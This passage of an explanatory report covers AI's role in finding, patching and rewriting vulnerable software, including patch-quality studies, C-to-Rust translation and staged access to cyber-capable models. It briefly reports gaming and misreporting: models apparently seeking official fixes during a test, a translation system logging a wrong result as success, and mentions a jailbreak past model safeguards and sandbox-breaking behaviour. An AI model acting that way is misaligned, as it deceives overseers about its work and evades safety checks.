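Better reports can take longer to handle. A maintainer can dismiss an invented report after finding that the function it describes does not exist, but has to trace a plausible one through the code and decide whether an attacker could benefit. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report. Once curl's team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, though the reports rarely include a fix.

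Few projects have a well-known lead developer like curl's Stenberg, who gives talks about the project's workload, but many have the same problem. He lists 28, including the Linux kernel, Python, git and Wireshark, and calls their maintainers understaffed, underfunded and overworked. New flaws in curl tend to be less serious than earlier ones, but Stenberg expects the load to grow before reports eventually slow, because the tools are still improving and the number of maintainers is not rising as fast.

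Companies face the same imbalance when they scan their own programs. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming half an hour per finding, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. If the company first had another AI discard the weakest 90% of findings, checking the rest would still cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

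GitHub and Microsoft tried to do more of this work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the companies' pilot, codenamed MDASH, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 5% became reports. Maintainers can handle 99 reports much more easily, but GitHub and Microsoft had to do the checking, and few finders have their resources.

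Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of a programme that the security firm ran with help from OpenAI. Dozens of its engineers used AI to find hundreds of bugs. They sent 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can accept directly, and 51 written reports of problems to 19 projects. A good pull request leaves the maintainer with less to do. But few projects can expect this much help from specialists, so the larger question is whether AI can write reliable fixes without them.

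### Whether AI can write the fixes

A patch that stops one attack is easy to write, but it is hard to be sure that the patch has removed the flaw. Suppose the exploit for the greeting function uses a 40-character name. A patch that rejects names longer than 30 characters would block that exploit, but a 20-character name would still overflow the 16-byte buffer. Deleting the greeting would block every such exploit but would also break the program.

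In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study that suggested AI is poor at repairing software flaws. Its researchers chose six recent, serious flaws whose repairs affected several files, functions or paths through the code. One was Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. One of the researchers explains in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they wanted flaws too new for the models to have seen the solutions in training.

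The researchers used two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Each model tried to repair each flaw 540 times, under three sets of working conditions and with nine different prompts, some of which contained wrong information. That made 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the rest:

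- 26.0% removed the flaw and did no other damage.
- 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

Trail of Bits published a reply in September, which Wheeler (2026) summarises in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to the reply, the models were told in some prompts to apply the wrong fix or not to test their work, and they ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

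The two firms measured different things. The 86% figure counts a patch as a success if it stops one known attack, so it would count the greeting patch that still lets a 20-character name through. Trail of Bits itself called the figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The 53.9% figure uses a stricter standard, but it averages results from good instructions and deliberately bad ones. A developer who knows the cause of a flaw would not give the model a false explanation, but one relying on a mistaken report might.

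1Password also tried to isolate the effect of the instructions. Its page, revised in October, gives a clean-fix rate of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique of the original paper, quotes the paper's figures as 65.0% and 15.2%. The two versions may define success differently, but the gap between 31% and 65% with correct guidance matters a great deal to a developer.

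The grading is another weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, according to the original paper, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Flyingpenguin reports that these grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. Some of the known errors made AI look better. The official Linux fix for Copy Fail, which the graders used as a model answer, contained a small mistake. The AI repeated it in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them.

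That example also shows why the study needed a comparison with people. The Linux maintainers had made the same mistake and corrected it in their next change. Without knowing how often human programmers get such complex repairs right on the first try, readers can't tell whether 26% is far below human level or fairly close to it.

Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. 1Password was using the paper, which criticised two patches from Patch the Planet, to launch a research team. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. Hussain used to work for Trail of Bits, as did everyone who wrote the 1Password paper.

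*PatchBench*, a University of Maryland study, provides better evidence. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) moved known flaws from 32 C and C++ projects into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model could not simply repeat the historical fix. This precaution was necessary because, on an older test, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own.

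The agents received a program, an input that crashed it and a crash report. Shen and colleagues then used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same flaw, along with harmless ones. A patch counted as correct only if it stopped all the crashes, matched a carefully checked repair's results on the harmless inputs, and passed the project's own tests.

| Agent | Stopped the supplied crash | Repaired the flaw correctly |
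|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

These results suggest that 1Password and Trail of Bits could both be roughly right about what they measured. An agent can stop nearly every supplied attack and still get two in five repairs wrong. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. Giving the best agent five times the budget raised its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

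Shen and colleagues examined failed patches from the best agent and found that half treated the symptom rather than the cause. One of their examples, from an earlier test, is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function is given too many values, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes didn't, and a later part of the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and crashed. The developers corrected the number, but the AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed. Other operations could still crash the same way, and if the first value happened to be a real list, the program silently used the wrong data.

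PatchBench probably understates how well AI repairs ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose only cases where the correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. In the older test, this was true of only 92 of 300 flaws. But PatchBench's checks were slightly too lenient. A manual review found that about 7% of the best agent's accepted patches had not fully removed the cause of the flaw, and correcting for that would lower the agent's score to about 55%.

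AI is improving at this work. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2% of the tasks, while the older GPT-5 solved 42.3%. General-purpose agents also did better than three systems built specifically to find and repair flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, even when both used the same model. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and software on 63 crashes from that contest. According to Shen and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than the software around it. 1Password's results may understate what AI can do, because the study left out both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, as CyberScoop notes.

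Better patches will help less if maintainers still have to check every one. The 1Password researchers, quoted by Wheeler, argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to approve a patch could usually have written one. Stenberg's experience supports this, since his team takes longer to confirm a flaw than to fix it. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic agreed that AI now produces patches faster than people can verify them. It recommended testing patches by running them and having experts make the final decision.

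An AI as good as a specialist could take over much of this checking. It could write the extra crashing inputs that Shen and colleagues used, compare the program's results before and after the change, and explain any differences. But maintainers would need to see a track record before they trusted it, and they would still be responsible if an update broke something.

### From the fix to the user's machine

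Distributors are trying to shorten their part of the delay. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, used to update Ubuntu's kernel in cycles of about four weeks, with overlapping two-week cycles for the most serious flaws. Even the two-week cycle was too slow for Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026. Canonical announced in *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) that it had started the next security cycle early, on 3 May, and would release the new kernels as soon as testing was complete.

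In September Canonical moved all kernel fixes to a single two-week release cycle. A fix that becomes ready at a random moment now waits one week on average for the next release, compared with two weeks under a four-week cycle. The change speeds up serious fixes less because they already had the shorter cycle. Canonical also aims to offer a temporary workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, if a safe one exists, such as switching off the faulty feature until the fix is ready.

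AI only partly explains the change. In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical also points out that the kernel's developers now assign their own CVE numbers and give one to almost any bug that can affect a running system. The number of CVE records has therefore grown more than the number of dangerous flaws, but distributors still have to deal with each record.

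Shorter cycles do not help if the fix never gets into the release. Developers usually fix a flaw first in the main branch, the version of the code they are working on, and then have to backport the fix, which means copying it into the older versions that people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), a researcher at Orca Security describes searching public projects for fixes that nobody had copied into the latest release, and says he found thousands.

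Such a gap can be more dangerous than an undiscovered flaw. Anyone can read the repair in the project's public history, and Nisimi found that the developers' notes often gave the number of the security advisory. An attacker therefore learns where the flaw is and that its developers consider it a security problem, while users who have installed the latest release believe they are protected. Nisimi thinks the usual causes are mundane: only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams often lack automatic backporting or forget to use it.

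His figure of thousands comes from his own scan, and some of the cases may be harmless or affect versions that hardly anyone runs. AI could still do a lot to solve this problem. A maintainer could have an agent compare every security fix with every supported version, which is much easier than finding a new flaw. Attackers can run the same comparison, so maintainers who don't do it soon may find out which fixes are missing only after an attack.

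### Secrets that are hard to keep

Coordinated disclosure works only if a flaw stays secret until the maintainers release a fix or the deadline passes. The deadline exists because some software makers would otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. Software makers took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite, so a 90-day deadline left most of them some time to spare.

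Valid reports can arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws they describe. Suppose a volunteer can give a project one day a week, and each report takes a day to assess and repair. The volunteer can deal with about 13 reports before a 90-day disclosure deadline. If 40 arrive together, about 27 will become public without a fix. A longer deadline would give the volunteer more time to fix the flaws, but it would also give attackers more time to find them independently.

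AI can also turn a small leak about a flaw into an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a developer who found that AI agents could work out an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. The developer concluded that a rumour may now be enough to produce an exploit, and that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

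A flaw in the web language PHP illustrates both dangers. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz discovered the flaw with the help of AI on 19 August 2026. Within two days, its researchers had confirmed that an attacker could run code on sites using Drupal or WordPress, two popular website systems, without logging in. They told PHP's security team on 24 August. The next entry in the timeline is PHP's acknowledgement, on 21 September. Later, someone released a video of a working attack that revealed a few more details. Its owner deleted it, but copies spread on social media and helped other people build exploits, which circulated widely on 21 October.

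Maintainers can respond by telling fewer people or by acting faster, but both have drawbacks. Open-source projects often warn the main distributors in advance so that everyone can release a fix on the same day. If projects stop giving these warnings, fewer people can leak the secret, but users of those distributions stay exposed for longer after the announcement. If maintainers release fixes within days, they have less time for testing, and some users may delay the next update after a faulty one. Canonical's quick workarounds are a sensible compromise, because users can often undo a workaround more easily than an update.

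### Software that nobody will update

Working faster won't help some software, because nobody is left to repair it. Anthropic's 1,452 unanswered reports probably include some to abandoned projects, though some maintainers may just be busy and not have replied yet. AI could write a fix for an abandoned open-source program, and a distributor could then include the fix or drop the program. People who downloaded the program directly would keep the vulnerable version unless they happened to look for a new one.

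Devices such as cameras, routers and industrial controllers are harder to repair because many accept only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. This requirement stops criminals from installing their own software, but if the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, it also stops a volunteer or an AI from installing a repair. The owner can still disconnect the device, place it behind a firewall or replace it, but a household may not know that it needs to take any of these steps, and a factory may have to stop production to take them.

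The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to reduce this problem. One of its main duties, in force since 11 September 2026 under the original timetable, requires manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty covers products already on the market, but it does not force manufacturers to repair the many flaws that AI finds before anyone attacks them.

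From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. Most of these rules do not apply to products sold before that date unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. A camera sold in 2026 could therefore stay in use well into the 2030s without the Act ever requiring its maker to update it. The Act also largely exempts volunteers who do not make money from their software, so it will not require them to work through their backlogs.

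The usual reason for a disclosure deadline also fails for such devices, because publishing the flaw cannot lead to a fix. Publication can still warn owners who are able to disconnect or replace the device, but it also alerts attackers to a flaw in every device that stays in use. Secrecy protected the owners of those devices better when few people could find the flaw. If anyone with a cheap model can find it, secrecy mainly keeps owners from learning that they should unplug the device.

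## Whether old code can be rewritten or proved safe

Patching removes flaws one at a time. An AI that can write code in any language could instead replace the whole program, either by translating it into a language that prevents certain types of flaw or by writing a new version along with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. Both ideas are decades old, but cost ruled them out for nearly all software. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line.

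### How Rust prevents memory errors

Most translation projects choose Rust because it runs about as fast as C and works alongside existing C code. A Rust array has a known length, and the program checks that each access stays within the array. If the greeting function used a 16-byte Rust array, a 40-character name would stop the program instead of overwriting the return address.

Rust also prevents a program from using memory after freeing it.

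```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let greeting = &name;       // refer to the text
drop(name);                 // free its memory
println!("{greeting}");     // try to use it anyway
```

A C compiler would accept the equivalent code, and the program might then read whatever had replaced the text. The Rust compiler tracks which variable owns each piece of memory and which others refer to it. It rejects this program because `greeting` still refers to the text when `drop` frees it.

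Some code has to work with raw memory addresses, so Rust lets programmers mark a block as `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, note that Rust's full guarantee requires a program and everything it depends on to avoid `unsafe`. Even then, a program can stop unexpectedly. Wallach gives the example of a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, when Rust code assumed that a missing value was present. An attacker who can cause such a stop can interrupt a service but does not gain control of it.

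### Why mechanical translation keeps the danger

C2Rust, a well-known translation tool, converts C line by line using fixed rules. A C pointer is only an address, and the code often doesn't record how long the array it points to is or which function should free it. C2Rust therefore keeps the raw address and marks the code `unsafe`, so an overflow in the C version remains in the Rust version.

A language model can often work out what the programmer meant. Wallach shows a short C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer, where a long input can overwrite the variable that records a successful login. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust and replaced the buffer with an ordinary string, which removed the overflow. But the correct password is still hardcoded, a mistake Rust does not prevent, and anyone who examines the binary can find it.

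### DARPA's translation programme

Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C code into Rust automatically. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the goal is to match the quality a skilled Rust programmer would produce. Six teams began work in June 2025.

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory judges translations from C to Rust. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same output as the C program on every test, including tests the teams have not seen. The laboratory does not claim that this proves the two programs equivalent.

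It is also unclear whether the new program should reproduce the old behaviour or stop with an error where the old one would have overflowed a buffer. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change in behaviour the worst option. Safety is hard to measure too. One team produced a safe function with an `unsafe` wrapper around it, but the wrapper did all the work and never called the safe function.

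One of the TRACTOR systems, ACTOR, gives a general-purpose coding agent a few hundred words of instructions. The agent translates the program, then writes tests that run the C and Rust versions on the same inputs, and corrects the Rust wherever the outputs differ (Schesch and Ernst, 2026, *Agentic C to Rust translation*). ACTOR correctly translated all 128 configurations of SPHINCS+, a program for digital signatures, but only 36 without the testing step.

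ACTOR passed 325 of the benchmark's 338 cases for a total of $93. Its overall pass rate is raised by 128 cases that are versions of SPHINCS+, all of which it passed. On the other 210 cases, ACTOR passed 197 and C2Rust passed 204. ACTOR produced less `unsafe` code, about 50% of its output compared with 70% for C2Rust. Its share was still that high mainly because the benchmark required Rust libraries that existing C programs could use without changes. On another benchmark without this requirement, only about 1% of ACTOR's code was `unsafe`.

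DARPA also had six new translators attempt libgit2, a library for working with the version-control system git. According to Schesch and Ernst, DARPA reported that only ACTOR's translation came close to being correct.

### Larger translations

Other projects in 2026 translated programs that people already used.

| Program | Original language and size | Test results | Time and AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
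| SPHINCS+ | C, 6,611 lines | Passed in all 128 configurations | 76 minutes, $3.61 |
| Six language interpreters | C, 6,000 to 23,000 lines each | Passed all supplied tests, but only 62% to 92% of new ones | 28 to 90 hours, $460 to $1,780 each |
| Front end of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | C++, about 25,000 lines once in Rust | Identical output on 65,359 tests | About two weeks |
| Bun, a system for running JavaScript | Zig, 535,496 lines | Passed its whole test suite, with 19 known new bugs | 11 days, about $165,000 |

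The known costs are well under a dollar a line, far below Wallach's estimate of $1,000. But they don't include the time people spent directing and checking the work.

Interpreters are programs that run code in languages such as JavaScript, and that code often comes from strangers. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, had agents strip each interpreter down to a minimal version, translate that, and then restore one feature at a time. To test the effect on security, they put 20 past vulnerabilities back into one of the interpreters before translating it. The translation eliminated the memory-safety flaws. But the translated interpreters fail at least 8% of new tests, so they are not ready to replace the originals.

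Ladybird, a new web browser, had much better tests. Ladybird (2026) reports that the Rust version produced the same bytes as the C++ version in every test. Kling (2026) decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of short instructions.

Bun is the largest of these translations. It was originally written in Zig, which, like C, leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes running about 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. In one case they found code that the Rust compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

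All 19 new bugs have since been fixed. One came from a line that updated some data inside a check. Zig always runs such a check, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the released version, so the update was lost too. Another came from an off-by-one error in the Zig code that the translation accidentally made easier to trigger. Here the rewrite helped, because Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of an array.

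By July, the new version had introduced 19 bugs and fixed 128 that people could reproduce in the old one. That is a good result, although some of the fixes came from other work on Bun, most of the bugs were probably not vulnerabilities, and users may find more new bugs later.

### Mistakes that the tests miss

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined the published output of 11 AI translation systems, including ACTOR. Hassnain ran the C and Rust versions on new inputs and ignored differences that arose only from undefined behaviour in the C code. The tests found 160 defects, including some in every system's output, and 93 of them caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

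One system translated `tail`, a standard tool that shows the end of a file, into Rust. In the original, `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes, but in the translation it prints the last three lines. The translation stored the user's choice in a new variable that the rest of the program never read. The system logged this translation as a success.

The systems' checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem. Hassnain's tests missed mistakes too, catching between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted, depending on the system.

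About half of ACTOR's defects involved reading numbers, for example rejecting " 12" because of the space in front. Even small defects like this can matter because programs often base security decisions on how they read their input. If a filter and the program behind it read the same message differently, an attacker may be able to get a forbidden request past the filter.

Several of these systems used models that are now old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Programmers also make mistakes in this work. Schesch and Ernst report that when people translated the tests for 100 C projects into Rust for a benchmark, 13 of the resulting test suites contained errors.

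Even a perfect translation would preserve logic flaws such as the password-reset mistake. ACTOR instructs its agent not to fix bugs in the C code, because otherwise nobody could tell an intended change from a translation error.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers one at a time. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it under stated assumptions. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

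The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed its main proof in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on general methods and tools. The developers found 144 defects in the C code while proving it, after testing and use had found 16. At the same rate, proving 30 million lines correct would take about 70,000 person-years.

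CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. The work took about six person-years. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. The few bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

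Both proofs depend on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some start-up code and code in assembly language worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. If an assumption is false, the program can fail even though every step of the proof is valid.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

The specification can also be incomplete. Consider a function that returns a customer's new balance after a withdrawal.

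```rust
fn withdraw(balance: i64, amount: i64) -> i64 {
    if amount <= balance { balance - amount } else { balance }
}
```

Suppose the bank's specification is that a balance of zero or more never becomes negative. The proof has two cases. If the amount is no greater than the balance, subtracting it leaves zero or more. Otherwise the balance doesn't change. The proof is valid for ordinary whole numbers, but it assumes that every number fits in the 64 bits available to store it.

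But the function accepts negative amounts, like the withdrawal check in the earlier example. If a customer with $50 asks to withdraw −$100, the function returns a new balance of 50 − (−100) = $150. The program still meets its specification because the balance never became negative.

The bank could add the rule that a withdrawal must never increase the balance. The proof would then fail, and trying to repair it would reveal the problem with negative amounts. But a function that always returned zero would satisfy both rules while emptying every account. A complete specification would require the function to subtract the amount if it is between zero and the balance, and otherwise leave the balance unchanged. This specification is about as long as the program, and it still does not cover who may withdraw the money.

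For a translation, the old program can serve as the specification. This saves the work of writing one but preserves the old program's logic flaws. VERT, one of the systems Hassnain examined, tried this on small functions, using a tool that can check every input within a limited range. For the input 3, one C function returned 15 and its Rust translation returned 9, yet according to VERT's records the tool had approved the translation. The person who set up the check had made a mistake, and in all 90 recorded approvals the tool never reached the line that compared the two results.

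### How far AI reduces the cost of proof

Writing proofs suits AI because the checker rejects every invalid attempt. A model can be wrong a thousand times and still produce a proof people can rely on, which is not true of a model that writes patches. In 2024 AutoVerus, a research system for proving Rust code correct, found valid proofs for more than 90% of 150 small tasks, over half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to a language model. AI has become much better at machine-checked mathematics since then.

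These results do not show that proving a whole operating system correct now takes equally little work. But the proof of seL4 took roughly nine times as much work as designing and writing it. If AI could have written the entire proof, the rest would have taken only two or three person-years, including about four months to write the main specification.

AI would save less work on most old programs. The seL4 team designed its system to make the proof manageable and knew what each operation should do. A 30-year-old billing program may have no specification except its own behaviour, some of which is wrong. Wallach points out that old programs also often lack good tests. AI could propose a specification from the code and its manuals, but someone who knows the business would have to decide which odd behaviours are mistakes. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof might also make its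 task easier by leaving out a difficult requirement.

People can avoid part of this problem by proving a narrower property, such as that the program never writes outside its memory. That property means much the same for every program, so nobody has to write a separate specification for each one. The Rust compiler already enforces it for safe code, so `unsafe` blocks are an obvious place to use AI-written proofs.

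### A memory flaw in a memory-safe program

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor whose developers had used a memory-safe language. The flaw let the model write to a host computer's memory from a customer's virtual machine. Carlini and colleagues trace it to an `unsafe` operation or its equivalent. They did not name the program in April because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw.

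Such a program can't avoid these operations entirely, because it controls hardware, which works with raw addresses. But reviewers can use the markings to decide where to look. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or roughly 4%, were in `unsafe` blocks. Reviewers can't ignore the other 96%, because a safe function may calculate a wrong position and pass it to an `unsafe` block that uses it without checking. Still, searching Bun for memory flaws is now a much smaller job than when they could be almost anywhere.

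Wallach suggests rewriting parsers first. A parser turns incoming bytes, such as a PDF file or a web request, into data the program can use, so it is often the first code an attacker can reach. He estimates that handwritten C and C++ parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVE records. Even if the true share is much lower, replacing a program's parser could remove much of its risk with a small fraction of the work of a full rewrite.

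### Flaws in AI-written code

Some people use AI to replace old code, but many more use it to write new code. Aitel and Geer (2025) report in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code at the end of 2024. They argue that nobody had good measurements of whether AI makes more, fewer, or different mistakes than people do.

In early tests, AI often wrote insecure code. In 2021, researchers at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, 89 programming situations in which security mistakes are common. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. SusVibes, a benchmark from December 2025, tested agents on adding features to real projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of the 200 tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure.

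Neither result shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. SusVibes consists of tasks on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, so those programmers would have scored zero. The models tested are also out of date. But both tests show that code can do what the user asked and still be insecure, and a user who checks only whether it works will not notice.

Schneier expects much of this new code to be what he calls instant software, programs that AI writes for one person or organisation and that may be deleted after a single use. He gives no figures, but he thinks most of it is currently full of vulnerabilities, partly because AI writes insecure code and partly because the people who request it don't understand security.

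Even so, he sees some advantages for defenders. Attackers usually have no copy of a made-to-order program to study, a flaw in it affects one organisation instead of millions, and attackers have little time to attack a program that exists for an hour. These advantages disappear if the program's owner uploads it to a shared library, where attackers can study it. They also shrink if the program stays on a network for years, which Schneier expects many such programs to do. The programs may also be less varied than they look. If millions of people ask the same few models for similar programs, many of them will get programs with the same mistake, and an attacker could look for it by asking the model for a similar program.

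AI that can find flaws could also check new code before anyone runs it, as the reviewing agents did for Bun. The cost is small for a company with a security team. Someone who wants a quick tool for tracking invoices may not think to ask for a check, so it matters a lot whether coding tools check automatically.

Nobody has measured whether new code adds flaws faster than rewriting removes them, and the total number of flaws could be a misleading measure of security. If a company rewrites an internet server and removes 40 memory-safety flaws, while its employees use AI to create internal tools containing 100 flaws, it ends up with 60 more flaws than before. It may still be safer, because outsiders can reach the server but not most of the tools.

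The total number of software flaws is probably growing because AI makes it easy to write more software. In well-tested programs with active maintainers, such as Bun and Ladybird, rewriting can plausibly remove memory-safety flaws faster than it adds new mistakes. But a rewrite, like a patch, protects only the people who install it.

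## Who gets the capability first and how long a head start lasts

Patching and rewriting software takes time, so the argument that defenders will eventually benefit depends partly on them getting the tool first. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give them a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview.

### From 50 organisations to open applications

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with 11 outside partners: Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It withheld the model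 from everyone else because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous output.

Most of these partners make software that many others depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic gets the update without having used Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check which countries or utilities it left out. Anthropic wrote that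 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 partners would be about one in a thousand of those who need them.

A week later Anthropic announced a successor in two versions. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse. If a user asked Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

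Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all Glasswing partners on 12 June. The US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique. If 1% of attempts still got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

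In August Anthropic began to let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers received a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs, because they cannot ask for an exploit. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who managed to get someone else's code scanned. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

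Direct access opened to more people on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
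| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a two-week target for Red Team Access reviews, but demand has slowed them. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier to which Glasswing members are moving. All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks meant to shut down a service.

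Anthropic released its current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model at the same price and differ only in their safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Both can be true if most of the requests that now get through were harmless, but the percentage doesn't show whether they were.

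### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, in late April, about two weeks after Glasswing began. By 7 May the model had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in web software. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified defender, the model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure, will prepare that attack too. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be more skilled.

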